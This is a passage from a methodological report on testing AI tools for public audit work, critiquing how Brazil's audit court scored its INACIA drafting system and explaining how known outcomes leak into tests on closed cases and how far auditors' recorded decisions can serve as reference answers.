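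The F1 score is the same under either set of definitions, but the choice affects how an auditor would have to revise the drafts. Under the authors' definitions, INACIA included 59% of what the auditors proposed, but only 40% of its own points appeared in the auditors' text, so an auditor would spend much of the time deleting. Under the usual definitions, INACIA left out 60% of the auditors' points, and an auditor would have to write them. The authors conclude that INACIA leaves out too much, which fits the usual definitions but conflicts with their own.

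The lowest values in the table are also inconsistent. At least one case had a precision of zero, but no case had a recall below 0.059. In that case, GPT-4 found none of one text's points in the other, but found at least one match when it compared them in the opposite direction. If two texts share a point, both comparisons should find it, even if one text contains more points than the other. At least some of the scores therefore depend on how GPT-4 worded the checklist.

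The published example of a checklist has five points: checking that the complaint is admissible, considering whether to join it to a related case, deciding on the rejection of the requested suspension, informing the complainant, and considering whether to close the file. All five count equally, although the decision on the suspension could determine whether a contract goes ahead and informing the complainant is routine. According to the paper, each point should be a statement that a draft either supports or does not, such as "The case is admissible", but the points in the example are tasks. A draft that found the complaint inadmissible would therefore still have completed the first task.

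A standard text that declared the complaint admissible, informed the complainant and closed the file could cover three of the five points, or 0.60. That is close to INACIA's average of 0.592, if precision means what the authors' definition implies. One checklist is too little to show that a template would do as well across all 122 cases. But TCU already had software that generated template drafts for procurement complaints, and the authors could have scored those drafts the same way. They could also have asked a second auditor to write recommendations for a few of the cases. Without either comparison, nobody can tell whether 0.43 is poor or close to what two competent auditors would score when compared with each other.

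### The draft as the right answer

INACIA's reference label was the proposal in the auditors' first note, but the judges may reject that proposal. In the guard auction, a tool that recommended an immediate suspension would have lost points because the auditors had wanted to hear the labour court first, even though its recommendation matched the reporting judge's position.

Using the first note as the label is still defensible. The system is meant to help auditors write that note, and they wrote it early, from much the same papers as INACIA reads. The final ruling may depend on replies that arrive months later, which it would be unfair to expect a tool to predict. However, the auditors sometimes used other information. In the guard auction, they had also searched public websites for missing documents, and in the example checklist the auditor knew of a related case. A tool that reads only the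 complaint, its attachments and a few legal databases may be unable to find this information.

The score therefore measures how closely INACIA matched the auditors at an early stage. Also comparing the recommendations with the rulings would have shown how often the judges followed the auditors in these 122 cases, and whether INACIA was ever closer to the ruling when it disagreed with the auditors.

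### GPT-4 as author, labeller and marker

GPT-4 extracted the reference answers from the auditors' notes, wrote the checklists and decided which points each text contained. It also did at least part of INACIA's work, including extracting the allegations. If it misinterpreted a procedural term, it could make the same mistake in both writing and marking INACIA's draft, and the error would not show in the score. It may also have scored text in its own style too highly. The average score was low, so any such bias had limits, but its size is unknown.

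Only one auditor checked the scoring, on just five examples with scores either below 0.3 or above 0.7. The auditor found the low-scoring texts inconsistent with the reference and the high-scoring ones consistent, so the scoring can separate very good matches from very bad ones. But the average F1 of 0.429 falls in the range that nobody checked, where a marker has to decide whether a partly right recommendation counts.

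The checklist method was also tested on SummEval, a public collection of summaries that people have rated. A correlation of 1 would mean that the method ranked the summaries exactly as the human raters did, and 0 that its ranking was unrelated to theirs. For consistency with the source text, the checklist method reached 0.605, compared with 0.507 and 0.449 for two earlier methods that also use language models. It did worse than the better of the two on relevance and coherence. The paper's "average" column gives 0.623 for the checklist method, although its four scores average 0.540. The 0.623 may instead be a correlation with an overall human rating, but then it is hard to compare with the figures for the other two methods, which are close to plain averages.

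A correlation of about 0.6 is useful for comparing methods, but it only weakly supports the paper's claim that the scoring correlates "highly" with human judgment. Judging whether a summary is faithful to a text also differs from judging whether two legal proposals would have the same effect. Hand-grading a random 30 of the 122 pairs of recommendations would have provided better evidence and been closer to what the companies had promised in their bid.

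### Thirty hours against twenty minutes

Pereira and colleagues estimate that the 30 hours auditors spend on a case cost about $1,750, while INACIA processes one in under 20 minutes for an initial $10. They add that INACIA's output still needs human review, and calculate that saving 1% of the human time would cover the system's cost. That is correct, since 1% of 30 hours is 18 minutes, worth $17.50. At the implied rate of $58 an hour, saving an auditor a little over ten minutes would cover the $10.

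But the study did not measure whether INACIA saves time. An auditor who signs the recommendations has to check each claim against the file, remove what is wrong and add what is missing. Suppose writing the first note takes six hours without the tool, and checking and repairing INACIA's version takes seven (both numbers are invented). The tool then adds an hour and about $68 to the case. An average F1 of 0.43 is too low for an auditor to skip the checking, and a wide spread in scores adds to the problem, because the auditor can't tell in advance which drafts are good.

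The two times also cover different work. The 30 hours are an estimate of everything the auditors do before the case goes to the judges. In a case like the guard auction, that includes analysing the agency's reply and writing a second note. In 20 minutes, INACIA drafts the first note from the papers filed at the start. The $10 also excludes the cost of building the system, for which the companies had bid 6.19 million reais. A better comparison would time some auditors working from INACIA's draft and others working from the file alone, then have a reviewer judge the notes without knowing which were which.

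### The authors on bias and oversight

Pereira and colleagues consider INACIA relatively well protected against bias. They write that the complaints it processes are not directed against individuals and that the system does not use anyone's personal traits. It also bases its answers on TCU's own case law, statutes and earlier cases.

The first point removes some familiar dangers, such as treating people differently by race or sex. But a complaint against an agency can still have consequences for a person. In the guard auction, the reporting judge considered holding an official personally liable but decided against it. The system could also treat the companies that file complaints unequally, for instance by doing worse on badly written complaints from small firms that cannot afford a lawyer.

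A system that relies on earlier decisions is less likely to invent its own standards, but it will tend to repeat any bias in those decisions. TCU's terms of reference mention more than 100 types of procurement irregularity, some with many past cases and others with few. A tool could do well on the common types and badly on the rare ones, but the authors report no results by type of irregularity, agency or complainant.

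They acknowledge that INACIA has little knowledge of which legal source takes precedence, for example statute or case law, or a newer law or an older one. This is a serious limitation in legal work, and the roads department dispute depended on this kind of question.

The authors reply that the auditors, and eventually the judges, remain responsible for every decision, and that TCU has no plans to remove human review. They also argue that INACIA's written reasons help an auditor find the relevant evidence even when its conclusion is wrong. No auditor used the output to work on a case, so the test did not examine this claim or measure how often auditors would notice a mistake.

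### What became of the prototype

*AssertIA*, an undated article by Mitchell, Leite and colleagues at TCU, describes a six-month proof of concept in which a prototype had to handle cases without human help. The contract would have ended there if the technology had proved unworkable. The article reports that the prototype could write the notes and that these matched the human ones in 40% of cases. The court concluded that the project was feasible but that an auditor had to be involved throughout.

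The prototype in the article is almost certainly INACIA, although the article does not use that name. The article and the INACIA paper concern the same procurement and share two authors, and the paper describes work from the proof-of-concept stage. The source of the article's 40% figure is less clear. The closest figure in the paper is the recall of 0.401, which is an average share of checklist points. A tool can match 40% of the points in every case without fully matching any case. Either the court's staff made a separate count that they do not describe, or the article gives the recall figure a different meaning.

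The replacement, AssertIA, works quite differently. It prepares a report on the case with the allegations, the legal questions and a timeline, and links each item to the page it came from. The auditor then discusses the case with a group of AI agents, each responsible for one task, and must state a view in writing at every step. In one example, the auditor says it is unreasonable to require bidders to own an asphalt plant, and asks an agent to write the legal argument for that view. The latest pilot version in the article dates from March 2025, and the contract provided for further development until October 2026. AssertIA is separate from the court's general chatbot, which is described in *ChatTCU* (Silva, Santos and colleagues, 2024).

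The INACIA test is a poor guide to AssertIA because the auditor supplies AssertIA's conclusion, so comparing it with an old decision mostly tests the auditor. Closed cases could still show whether the timeline is right, the list of allegations is complete and the links lead to passages that support the text. They could also show what happens when an auditor starts from a wrong conclusion. A tool that can produce a good argument for any conclusion could make a mistake more persuasive. Mitchell and colleagues say that the court plans a feature in which two agents argue opposite sides of an allegation, which might help.

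They report time savings of more than 20% on most of the tasks tested, but do not say how many auditors took part or how they measured the time. When it planned the project, the court estimated that cutting the time spent on cases by 20% would save work worth 10 million reais a year. Saving 20% on several tasks would save 20% on a case only if those tasks made up nearly all of the work. The estimate implies that this work costs about 50 million reais a year. Pereira and colleagues' figures (2,000 cases at $1,750 each) come to about 17.5 million reais at five reais to the dollar, so the two calculations probably do not cover the same work.

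Mitchell and colleagues give no score for AssertIA on closed cases. A short search in Portuguese and English found no later test of this kind by any audit institution, but the search did not cover Spanish, and institutions may well run such tests without publishing them.

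## How the known outcome can leak into a test on old cases

A test on a closed case is informative only if the tool works from what the auditors had at the time. Leakage is information in the test that gives away the outcome and was not available while the case was open. It can enter an audit test in four ways. Papers written after the decision may still be in the file, the search database may hold the ruling or later precedents, the published ruling may be in the model's training data, and the developers may have tuned their prompts on the same cases they later used for scoring. Any of these can give the tool a score on old cases that it could not repeat on open ones.

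### Papers written after the decision

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a tool could have written the auditors' first note in the Brazilian guard auction. That note is item 28 in the file, so the tester should withhold it and everything after it. If the tester loads the whole closed file, the tool can copy the note.

Papers added later in a case can also mislead a tool. In the guard auction, the judge suspended the auction because he thought the matter could not wait. If INACIA found his order in the file, it would apply its rule that a suspended purchase is not urgent and get the wrong answer. Pereira and colleagues describe INACIA's input as the papers filed with the complaint, but its urgency step searches "all case documents" after the court has assigned the case to an auditor. They do not say whether they removed later papers from their closed files, so any leakage could have raised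 or lowered the score.

Leakage is harder to spot when it is in the wording. Researchers who try to predict court decisions have studied this problem for years, because they can rarely get the original filings and instead use the "facts" section of the published judgment. A judge writes that section knowing the result and selects the facts that matter for it. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, 2023) therefore separates three tasks: finding the outcome in a judgment, sorting judgments by outcome using the rest of their text, and forecasting the outcome from documents that existed before the decision, which is the only task of the three that resembles work on an open case.

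Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, reviewed 171 papers and found only 12 with data suitable for predicting decisions. Some of the other papers reported accuracy of 98% or 99%. Among the suitable studies that worked from text, only one reported accuracy above 70%.

The European Court of Human Rights often publishes a summary of a complaint years before it rules, so text written before the outcome was known can be compared directly with text written after. In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021) trained the same kinds of model on these early summaries and on the facts sections of the later judgments. On 540 cases decided in 2019, their best model had an F1 score, averaged over the two outcomes, of 0.92 with the judgment text and 0.64 with the early summaries. They found a gap in every year from 2016 to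 2019, but it disappeared in 2020, when the scores with judgment text fell sharply, and they could not explain why.

Part of that gap comes from legitimate information rather than leakage. The early summary gives only the applicant's side, while the judgment also reflects the government's reply and the court's investigation, which a forecaster could properly use once they existed. An audit institution is better placed than these researchers because it still has the original papers from both sides.

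In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the leakage in such texts. They predicted the outcomes of 33,158 UK Employment Tribunal claims from summaries of the judgments. An AI model wrote the summaries and was told to leave out the outcome, but human experts still found telltale wording in 25.6% of the test claims. The researchers then trained a simple model on only 200 three-word phrases that seemed to reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to". It scored 56.07 out of 100, compared with 62.27 for the same kind of model trained on all the phrases. Two legal experts who read the same summaries scored about 51.

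When Watson and colleagues removed the 200 phrases and retrained the model, it still scored 61.62. They conclude that useful information remains once the leaks are gone. This conclusion may be too optimistic, because another AI model had picked the phrases, and a law professor who checked 30 of its classifications agreed with only 53% of them. One supposed leak, "unauthorised deduction from", is part of the name of a common wage claim. The list probably included some harmless phrases and missed some revealing ones, so the small drop in score does not show that little leakage remained.

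Sometimes the document given to a model contains the answer. In *Multi-Legal-Bench*, Ovcharov (2026) asked nine language models to classify decisions from five national court registries. In one Dutch task, the models had to tell judgments from advisory opinions. A simple keyword search got 96% right, compared with 50% for guessing. After Ovcharov blanked out the names of the categories, one model's score fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 lost only 0.1 points. A high score on the original text could therefore come from understanding the document or from finding the label. Most of the leaks came from the decisions themselves, but in Lithuania the download portal had added a header with the case type to all 1,000 documents. An export from an audit institution's case system could easily reveal the outcome in the same way, through a field such as "complaint upheld".

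### A search database that holds the ruling

INACIA searched the court's case law at two stages. Pereira and colleagues do not report removing the rulings on their 122 test cases from the database, or precedents issued after each complaint. Known outcomes could therefore have leaked into the test, but nobody has shown that this affected the result. The average match of 0.43 makes wholesale copying unlikely, though leaked rulings could still have raised the scores on some cases. They could also have lowered the scores on others, because the reference label was the auditors' first note and a ruling can differ from it. The developers could settle the question by counting in the search logs how often INACIA retrieved a ruling on the case it was working on.

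Later precedents can reveal a case's outcome even when the ruling in that case is missing. If a tool tested on a 2023 complaint like the one against the roads department could find the chamber's 2024 ruling, it would appear to be very good at predicting the outcome.

Leakage is worse on the open web. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes Google searches on 393 forecasting questions with known answers, limited to pages dated before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. Some pages had an old publication date but had been updated recently, and others showed current headlines in a sidebar. One conflict timeline ran to 2025 and listed no war, which revealed that none had broken out.

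They also measured how much the leaks improved forecasts, using the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On 93 questions for which an answer-revealing page existed, a model scored 0.244 with no search, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with the leakiest ones, so nearly all the apparent benefit of search on these questions came from leakage.

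Deleting late pages does not fully solve the problem, because the order of search results can also reveal the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "October 7" that was limited to pages from before 2022 but still ranked articles about conflict in the Middle East near the top. Their ranking reflected the attack of 2023, even though the pages were older. A legal database that ranks rulings by how often later rulings cite them would have the same problem.

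### Rulings the model read in training

The outcome of a case may leak through a model's training data even if the ruling is in neither the file nor the database, because developers train language models on huge amounts of public text. INACIA's test cases were all older than GPT-4, so the model's training data could have included some of the rulings. Pereira and colleagues report no check for this.

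Models know a lot of case law. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) used questions in which a model reads a passage from a US court opinion and chooses, from five options, what an earlier case had decided. Given only the earlier case's citation, the strongest models chose correctly 71% to 74% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But when the researchers replaced the case names and citations in the passage with invented ones, some models' accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points, so those models mostly did not need to recognise the case. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports that models memorise European human rights cases, especially much-discussed ones. A dispute over a guard contract is therefore probably safer test material than a scandal that newspapers covered for months.

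Telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date appears to solve only part of the problem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this instruction on nine models with 477 forecasting questions. Some of the questions had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and the rest after the latest. If the instruction had fully worked, the models would have done equally well on both groups, but it closed only 48% of the gap.

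The later questions might have been harder, so the researchers also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204, although the two scored about the same on questions about events after both models' training data ended.

Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably reveal whether the known outcome has leaked into it. In Li and colleagues' test, more than 98% of the written reasoning contained no references to later events, but the models still did better on the questions they had been told to forget. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes checking when each claim in the stated reasons became known. This catches explicit leaks, but not a remembered outcome that only makes the model more confident.

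Instructions to ignore later knowledge work better when a question asks about the later fact directly. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), researchers asked models to answer as if it were an earlier year. A model told that it is 2018, for example, should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them has not happened yet. Three models adjusted their answers in about 82.5% of cases when the question concerned the later fact itself, but in only 19.2% when a later event mattered indirectly, as in the Olympics example. Two models trained to reason at length adjusted their answers in 48% to 72% of the indirect cases. Indirect knowledge matters for audits because a model that has learned of a contractor's bankruptcy may take a complaint about that contractor's tender more seriously, even if it has not learned the ruling.

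Even a vague memory of the outcome can distort a score. Suppose a model would give a complaint a 40% chance of success from the papers alone, and the complaint succeeds. The squared error is 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.09. Zhang and Stadie (2026) derive this as a general result in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, assuming that memory pulls a forecast towards the truth.

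Better scores on cases from before a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, are not enough to show memorisation, although many testers treat them as a sign of it. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five did clearly better on the older of these questions. Models legitimately know more about the period close to their cutoff, and this knowledge becomes outdated. Testers cannot separate that effect from leakage using scores alone, however many cases they add.

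Ovcharov's comparison is more useful because it includes models with different training cutoffs. All nine models were less accurate on decisions from 2025 onwards than on those up to 2023, by 0.3 to 3.0 points. The two whose published cutoffs clearly fell before 2025 lost 2.4 and 2.1 points, which is within the range of the other seven. If memorisation had raised accuracy, these two should have lost more than models trained on data from both periods. He found no sign of memorisation, though a small effect could go undetected in such figures.

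### Prompts tuned on the test cases

The fourth route, testing a model on data that helped to build it, is much older than language models. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collects reviews of machine-learning studies from many sciences. The reviewers had found problems in 48 of 71 papers in clinical epidemiology, 11 of 58 in software engineering and all 62 in a review of radiology. The reviews looked for different flaws, so the figures do not give a rate for science as a whole, but the same basic mistakes, including this one, recurred in fields that had little contact with each other.

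INACIA's developers seem to have done this with their 122 cases. As a rough calculation, suppose they had tried 20 equally good versions of a prompt, each with a true average score of 0.43. With 122 cases and the reported spread in scores, the highest of 20 independent results would be about 0.47 by luck alone. Real versions would tend to succeed and fail on the same cases, so luck would add less. But developers who read the tool's mistakes and rewrite the prompt to fix them could raise the score by more than luck would.

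Related cases can cause the same problem. Two firms may complain about one tender, and a prompt tuned on the first complaint will have an advantage on the second. Watson and colleagues avoided this by never splitting claims from one judgment between the training and test sets.

### Rebuilding a case as it stood on a given day

No single precaution closes all four routes. An institution that wants a clean test can take the following steps, though each leaves some way for the outcome to leak.

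1. **Choose the decision and the moment.** For the auditors' first note in the guard auction, the tool gets the items filed before item 28. For their second draft, item 58, it gets everything up to item 57, including the suspension order, because the auditors had it too. The case system's record of when each paper entered the file is a better guide than the date printed on it. What the auditors added themselves remains a problem. They had captured screens from public websites, and their choice of pages could tell a tool what they suspected. The file may also lack things they knew, such as what someone told them by telephone.

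2. **Clean the file.** The tester removes status fields, closing dates and revealing file names, and restores earlier versions of any documents that staff have since replaced. A keyword search then shows whether simple words predict the outcome better than always guessing the most common one. If they do, someone has to look at the words, since a strong complaint may honestly contain different words from a weak one. Ovcharov recommends running the models again with the telltale words blanked out. Neither check can find hints that do not depend on particular words.

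3. **Freeze the search database.** The copy should contain only rulings published by the chosen day, and statutes as they stood then. A ruling signed on Monday but published on Friday was no use to an auditor on Wednesday. The tester also removes later summaries and notes that a precedent no longer applies, and switches off the open web. El Lahib and colleagues recommend stored web pages with reliable time stamps where a tool needs web material. A search engine developed later may still rank the old rulings with hindsight.

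4. **Choose cases from after the model's training cutoff.** The ruling must be later than the cutoff, and ideally the complaint should be too. The court suspended the guard auction in February 2024 and ordered its annulment in May, so a model trained on data up to March could have known about the suspension. With about 2,000 complaints a year in INACIA's scope, TCU would receive around 500 in three months, enough for a useful test. However, those that also closed within a few months would mostly be the quick ones. Published cutoffs are approximate, and a company may update a model without changing its name, so the tester should record the exact version.

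5. **Probe for remembered outcomes.** The tester gives the model only the case number, the agency and the date, and asks how the case ended. If the court rejects 80% of complaints, a model that is right 80% of the time may just be guessing "rejected". Next, the tester replaces names and numbers in the file with invented ones and compares the scores. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) describes another probe, in which a model has to pick the original wording of a text from several versions. A model can pass all of these and still have a memory that affects its answers.

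Zhang and Stadie's method estimates the effect of leakage, but it requires a similar model that cannot have seen the outcomes. In an invented example, the tool is right on 80% of older cases and 70% of newer ones, while the comparison model goes from 72% to 66%. If both models lose accuracy equally as their knowledge ages, 6 points of the tool's 10-point drop come from ageing and 4 from leakage. With only a few hundred cases, chance alone could produce a 4-point difference.

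6. **Lock away the final test cases.** Developers tune the tool on one group of cases and run it once on another, with all complaints about the same tender in the same group. This cannot remove what the developers already know. Auditors who help write the prompts may remember how the locked cases ended, and if the team changes the tool after seeing the final score, it needs fresh cases for the next test.

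## How consistent and how correct the recorded decisions are

Even a test with no leaks scores the tool against auditors' past decisions, which can be wrong. A decision is consistent if another auditor would have reached it from the same papers, but a consistent decision can still be incorrect. For example, every auditor might accept the same forged invoice. Agreement among auditors is therefore only weak evidence that their recorded decisions are a good answer key.

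### Several auditors, one file

Much of the research on agreement between auditors concerns internal controls, the checks an organisation uses to prevent errors and fraud, such as having one person approve a payment and another make it. Researchers describe an organisation on paper, vary its controls and ask auditors to rate them. Haron gave each auditor eight cases. Six were the same for everyone and showed whether the auditors agreed with each other. The seventh came from a planned set of combinations of eight controls, and the eighth repeated it to test whether an auditor would give the same answer twice. An institution could easily repeat a case in the same way. If an auditor decides the same file differently the second time, no tool can match both answers, which limits the score even a very good tool can reach.

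Studies have produced mixed results on whether experience makes auditors agree more, but familiarity with each other seems to. In an experiment at a state auditor's office, staff agreed more with each other the longer they had worked with the same group and the same superior. They may have taught each other the right answers or only the answers their unit preferred, and agreement alone cannot show which. A tool trained on the archive of one stable unit could therefore score very well by learning that unit's habits.

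*Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects That Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy* cites evidence that auditors are more likely to keep the previous year's risk rating if the new form arrives with it already filled in, even when the risk has changed. If ten annual audits of one agency have the same rating, nine of those ratings may be copies of the first, and a tester who counts them as ten independent judgements may overestimate the sample size.

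The audit manual may also affect how consistent the decisions are. In *Assessing Control Risk*, Morton and Felix tested whether the procedure auditors followed affected how much they agreed. Practising auditors assessed risk under one of two procedures, one based on a US auditing standard and the other on the 1988 standard that replaced it. An archive that spans a change of manual may contain a similar break between decisions made under the old and new manuals.

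Careful readers of the same kind of public audit file can differ in how much corruption they find. *Measuring Corruption from Text Data* (Muço, 2025) uses the work of two academic teams that counted acts of corruption in Brazilian federal audit reports on municipalities. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan counted an average of 1.93 per municipality. Jeffrey Timmons and Francisco Garfias, who tried to approximate their method, counted 3.76. The teams did not cover exactly the same municipalities, so differences between the reports may explain some of the gap, but Muço also notes that Ferraz and Finan applied a stricter rule. The two teams' counts matched for only 34 municipalities and were within one of each other for 99, including those 34.

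Two teams' counts can correlate highly despite a gap like this. If one team always counted twice as many acts as the other, the correlation would be perfect, but a tool that reproduced the stricter team's list would miss half of the acts the other team found.

### Inspections of finished audits

Regulators and colleagues sometimes reopen a finished audit and grade the work. The UK's National Audit Office (NAO) has both kinds of review. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, inspects a few of its financial audits each year, and the NAO's own reviewers check about 25. The NAO's *Transparency Report 2025-26* (2026) gives these results:

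| Audit year | Met the standard (FRC) | Share | Met the standard (NAO reviewers) | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020-21 | 5 of 9 | 56% | 17 of 26 | 65% |
| 2021-22 | 3 of 9 | 33% | 16 of 24 | 67% |
| 2022-23 | 3 of 7 | 43% | 15 of 23 | 65% |
| 2023-24 | 7 of 7 | 100% | 17 of 24 | 71% |
| 2024-25 | 6 of 7 | 86% | 17 of 25 | 68% |

The FRC passed 11 of the 25 NAO audits it reviewed in the first three years, and 13 of 14 in the last two. The pass rate in the NAO's own reviews rose only from 66% to 69%. Kate Mathers, who is in charge of the NAO's financial audits, told Parliament that the FRC aims to review the riskiest audits while the internal sample is broader, according to the Public Accounts Commission's *NAO Financial Audit Quality 2024-25* (2025). Perhaps the NAO improved its riskiest audits more than its ordinary ones. If so, the internal figure is the better guide to an archive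 made up mostly of ordinary cases.

The FRC's *Report of the Independent Supervisor on Auditors General* (2025), which covers only the companies that the NAO audits, shows passes rising from one in five to three in five and then five in five. The FRC warns that it does not select audits statistically, so such changes need not reflect a change in overall quality.

For most of its audits, the NAO also gives a separate opinion on regularity, which is whether the body spent its money as Parliament intended. The internal reviewers check that work, but the FRC does not. Two of the eight audits that failed the internal review in 2024-25 failed only because the file had too little evidence on regularity, and without that requirement the pass rate would have been 76%. An institution that wants a tool to find irregularities would therefore be relying on a part of the file that no outside inspector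 has checked.

English councils and health service bodies have private auditors, and the evidence on their audits has worse gaps. Local Government Lawyer's *Watchdog criticises shortcomings in local government audits* reports that four of the 20 major local audits inspected in the 2021-22 cycle needed significant improvements, and that inspectors found material errors in two sets of accounts that had already passed an audit. Two years later, six of eight inspected audits were good or needed only limited improvements, according to the FRC's *Major Local Audits* (2024). But health service audits made up six of the eight, and the FRC could not inspect the council audits it considered riskiest because they were unfinished. In its next round, FRC (2025) inspected six health service audits, all of which passed, and no council audits.

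At the end of September 2024, the average English council had two years of audits outstanding. The government set deadlines by which auditors had to publish whatever opinion they could. Many had too little evidence to give an opinion and could only disclaim. Eichler (2026) reports that 280 English local authority submissions for 2024-25 were unaudited or disclaimed. A careless export of these records might list a disclaimed audit as "no irregularity found", and a tool that flagged a real problem in those accounts would then lose points.

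Some of the FRC's findings show how an audit can go wrong unnoticed. One team had to make its own estimate of a figure and compare it with the accounts, but it based the estimate on the figure in the accounts, so the two were bound to match. Another team left an error uncorrected because it was below the usual threshold, although correcting it would have turned a reported surplus into a deficit.

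### Why a deficient file need not mean a wrong conclusion

The US has the most detailed published record of this kind, though it concerns audits of listed companies. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) counts an audit as seriously deficient if the auditor did not have enough evidence for the opinion. The share of seriously deficient audits across all the firms it inspected was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). For the four largest firms together, the share was 26% in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* gives 2025 rates of 5% to 13% for those four firms, and 33% and 34% for the next two.

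None of these rates measures the share of audit opinions that were wrong. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) lists three deficient audits among the 64 reviewed, but no incorrect opinions. In one of the deficient audits, the firm had not tested any controls over the prices a company used to record some of its revenue, though the prices may well have been right. The PCAOB often cannot tell whether a company's figures are right, because it has no direct access to the company's books and sees only what the auditor kept and what the company published. Anyone who re-reads a closed audit file years later will have the same difficulty.

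Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) argue in *The State of Audit Quality* that audits should be judged by whether their opinions are accurate. By that standard they find US audits very good. Since 2007, the rate at which companies have had to correct and reissue accounts because of a material error has been low compared with the 5% risk of a wrong opinion that auditors commonly treat as acceptable. They consider the objection that an auditor could do no work, sign a clean opinion and be right because most accounts are sound. They reply that the worry is that this auditor would miss an error if there were one, which is still a worry about accuracy.

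Their measure counts an opinion as accurate if nobody finds the error in the accounts, because a company reissues its accounts only after someone discovers an error. Corrections therefore give a minimum for wrong opinions, while inspections show how many opinions lacked support. The true error rate could be well above the correction rate and still far below the rate of unsupported opinions.

A deficient file is still a poor source of reference labels. If its papers do not support the recorded conclusion, a tool that returns "not proven" based on them may have assessed the evidence correctly, even if the auditor's conclusion was true.

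Inspectors' grades can also change when the audits do not. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that chance alone produced the drop from 20% to 8% at 1 in 14,000. Continuing the earlier trend would have given 14% to 17%. The post suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient since the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees it, replaced most of its board and cut its budget. The evidence is circumstantial, as the post acknowledges, and some of the improvement is probably real. But an institution that used inspection grades as labels would have the same problem whenever its inspectors changed.

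### Appeals and reversals

When a higher body overturns a decision, an archive gains a second opinion at no extra cost. A decision that nobody overturned may still be wrong, because it may never have been reviewed. In an invented example, a court issues 1,000 rulings, parties appeal against 100 of them, and the appeal judges overturn 30. Even if the appeal judges are always right, anywhere between 3% and 93% of the rulings could be wrong, because nobody has checked the other 900.

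The 30% reversal rate among the appeals is no better as an estimate. People tend to appeal when they think they can win, which pushes the rate up. They also appeal only when it is worth the money. An official fined 2,000 reais will probably pay even a clearly wrong fine if a lawyer would charge 5,000 to contest it.

In the American inspections, successful objections can only make the published findings milder. The PCAOB has to show a firm its draft inspection report, and the firm then has 30 days to object. Once the report is final, the firm has up to another 30 days to ask the SEC for a review before publication. The process is confidential, so investors never see the draft and cannot argue that the inspectors missed something, while the firm can argue that they found too much. Appeals in government audits also tend to make findings milder, because nobody appeals against a missed irregularity.

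How much an appeal shows about whether a decision was correct also depends on the standard of review. The SEC overturns a finding only if it was "arbitrary and capricious", which is a much lower bar for the finding than being correct. A decision that survives such a review is one a reasonable person could have made, but the opposite decision might also have survived. Before a tester gives extra weight to appealed cases, someone has to check whether the appeal body re-examined the evidence or only asked whether the first decision was defensible.

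### Random audits in Brazil and the United States

Auditors normally pick cases that look suspicious, which leaves the selective-labels gap described earlier. An institution can close part of that gap by choosing cases at random. In April 2003, Brazil's Comptroller General (Controladoria-Geral da União, or CGU), a federal agency separate from the audit court, began using the national lottery's machinery to choose municipalities for audit. Each round selected about 50 to 60 municipalities, and those with more than 500,000 inhabitants were exempt. A team then spent several days investigating how each municipality had used federal money and published a report, often with photographs. The agency carried out 2,194 of these inspections from 2003 to 2011.

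Because these municipalities were selected by a draw rather than on suspicion, their results are evidence about every municipality that could have been drawn, including those that no auditor would have thought to visit. An archive built this way could show whether a tool's flags are correct in places with a good reputation.

Muço built a corruption index from the reports without a language model, using a list of words and phrases, such as "ghost firm", to separate severe irregularities from less severe ones. The index combines five counts for each report: irregularities, severe irregularities, pages, lines and images. These counts tend to rise and fall together, and principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, reduces them to a single scale that captures about 80% of their joint variation.

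The index explains 73% of the variation in the academics' counts for the 34 municipalities where the two teams gave the same number, and 71% for the 99 where they differed by at most one. It explains only 38% of the variation in one team's full data and 49% in the other's. Muço interprets this as evidence that the index works best where human judgement is most reliable. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if the teams agreed mainly on easy reports.

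Another reason for caution about the highest figure, 73%, is that it comes from only 34 municipalities. The calculation gives each state its own baseline, to allow for differences between state audit teams. Brazil has 26 states and a federal district, so with this few municipalities the baselines alone could account for much of the fit, if the 73% includes them. This problem affects the result for 99 municipalities less, and the results on the full data much less.

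In later rounds, CGU's auditors marked the severe irregularities themselves. They counted 24.9 per municipality on average, and the index explains only 31% of the variation in their counts. The auditors judged severity by how much money the government might lose, while the academics looked at the nature of the act and whether it was criminal. A large overpayment caused by a careless clerk could therefore be severe by the auditors' definition but not by the academics'. A tool could score well against one set of labels and badly against the other, even if its account of what happened was correct.

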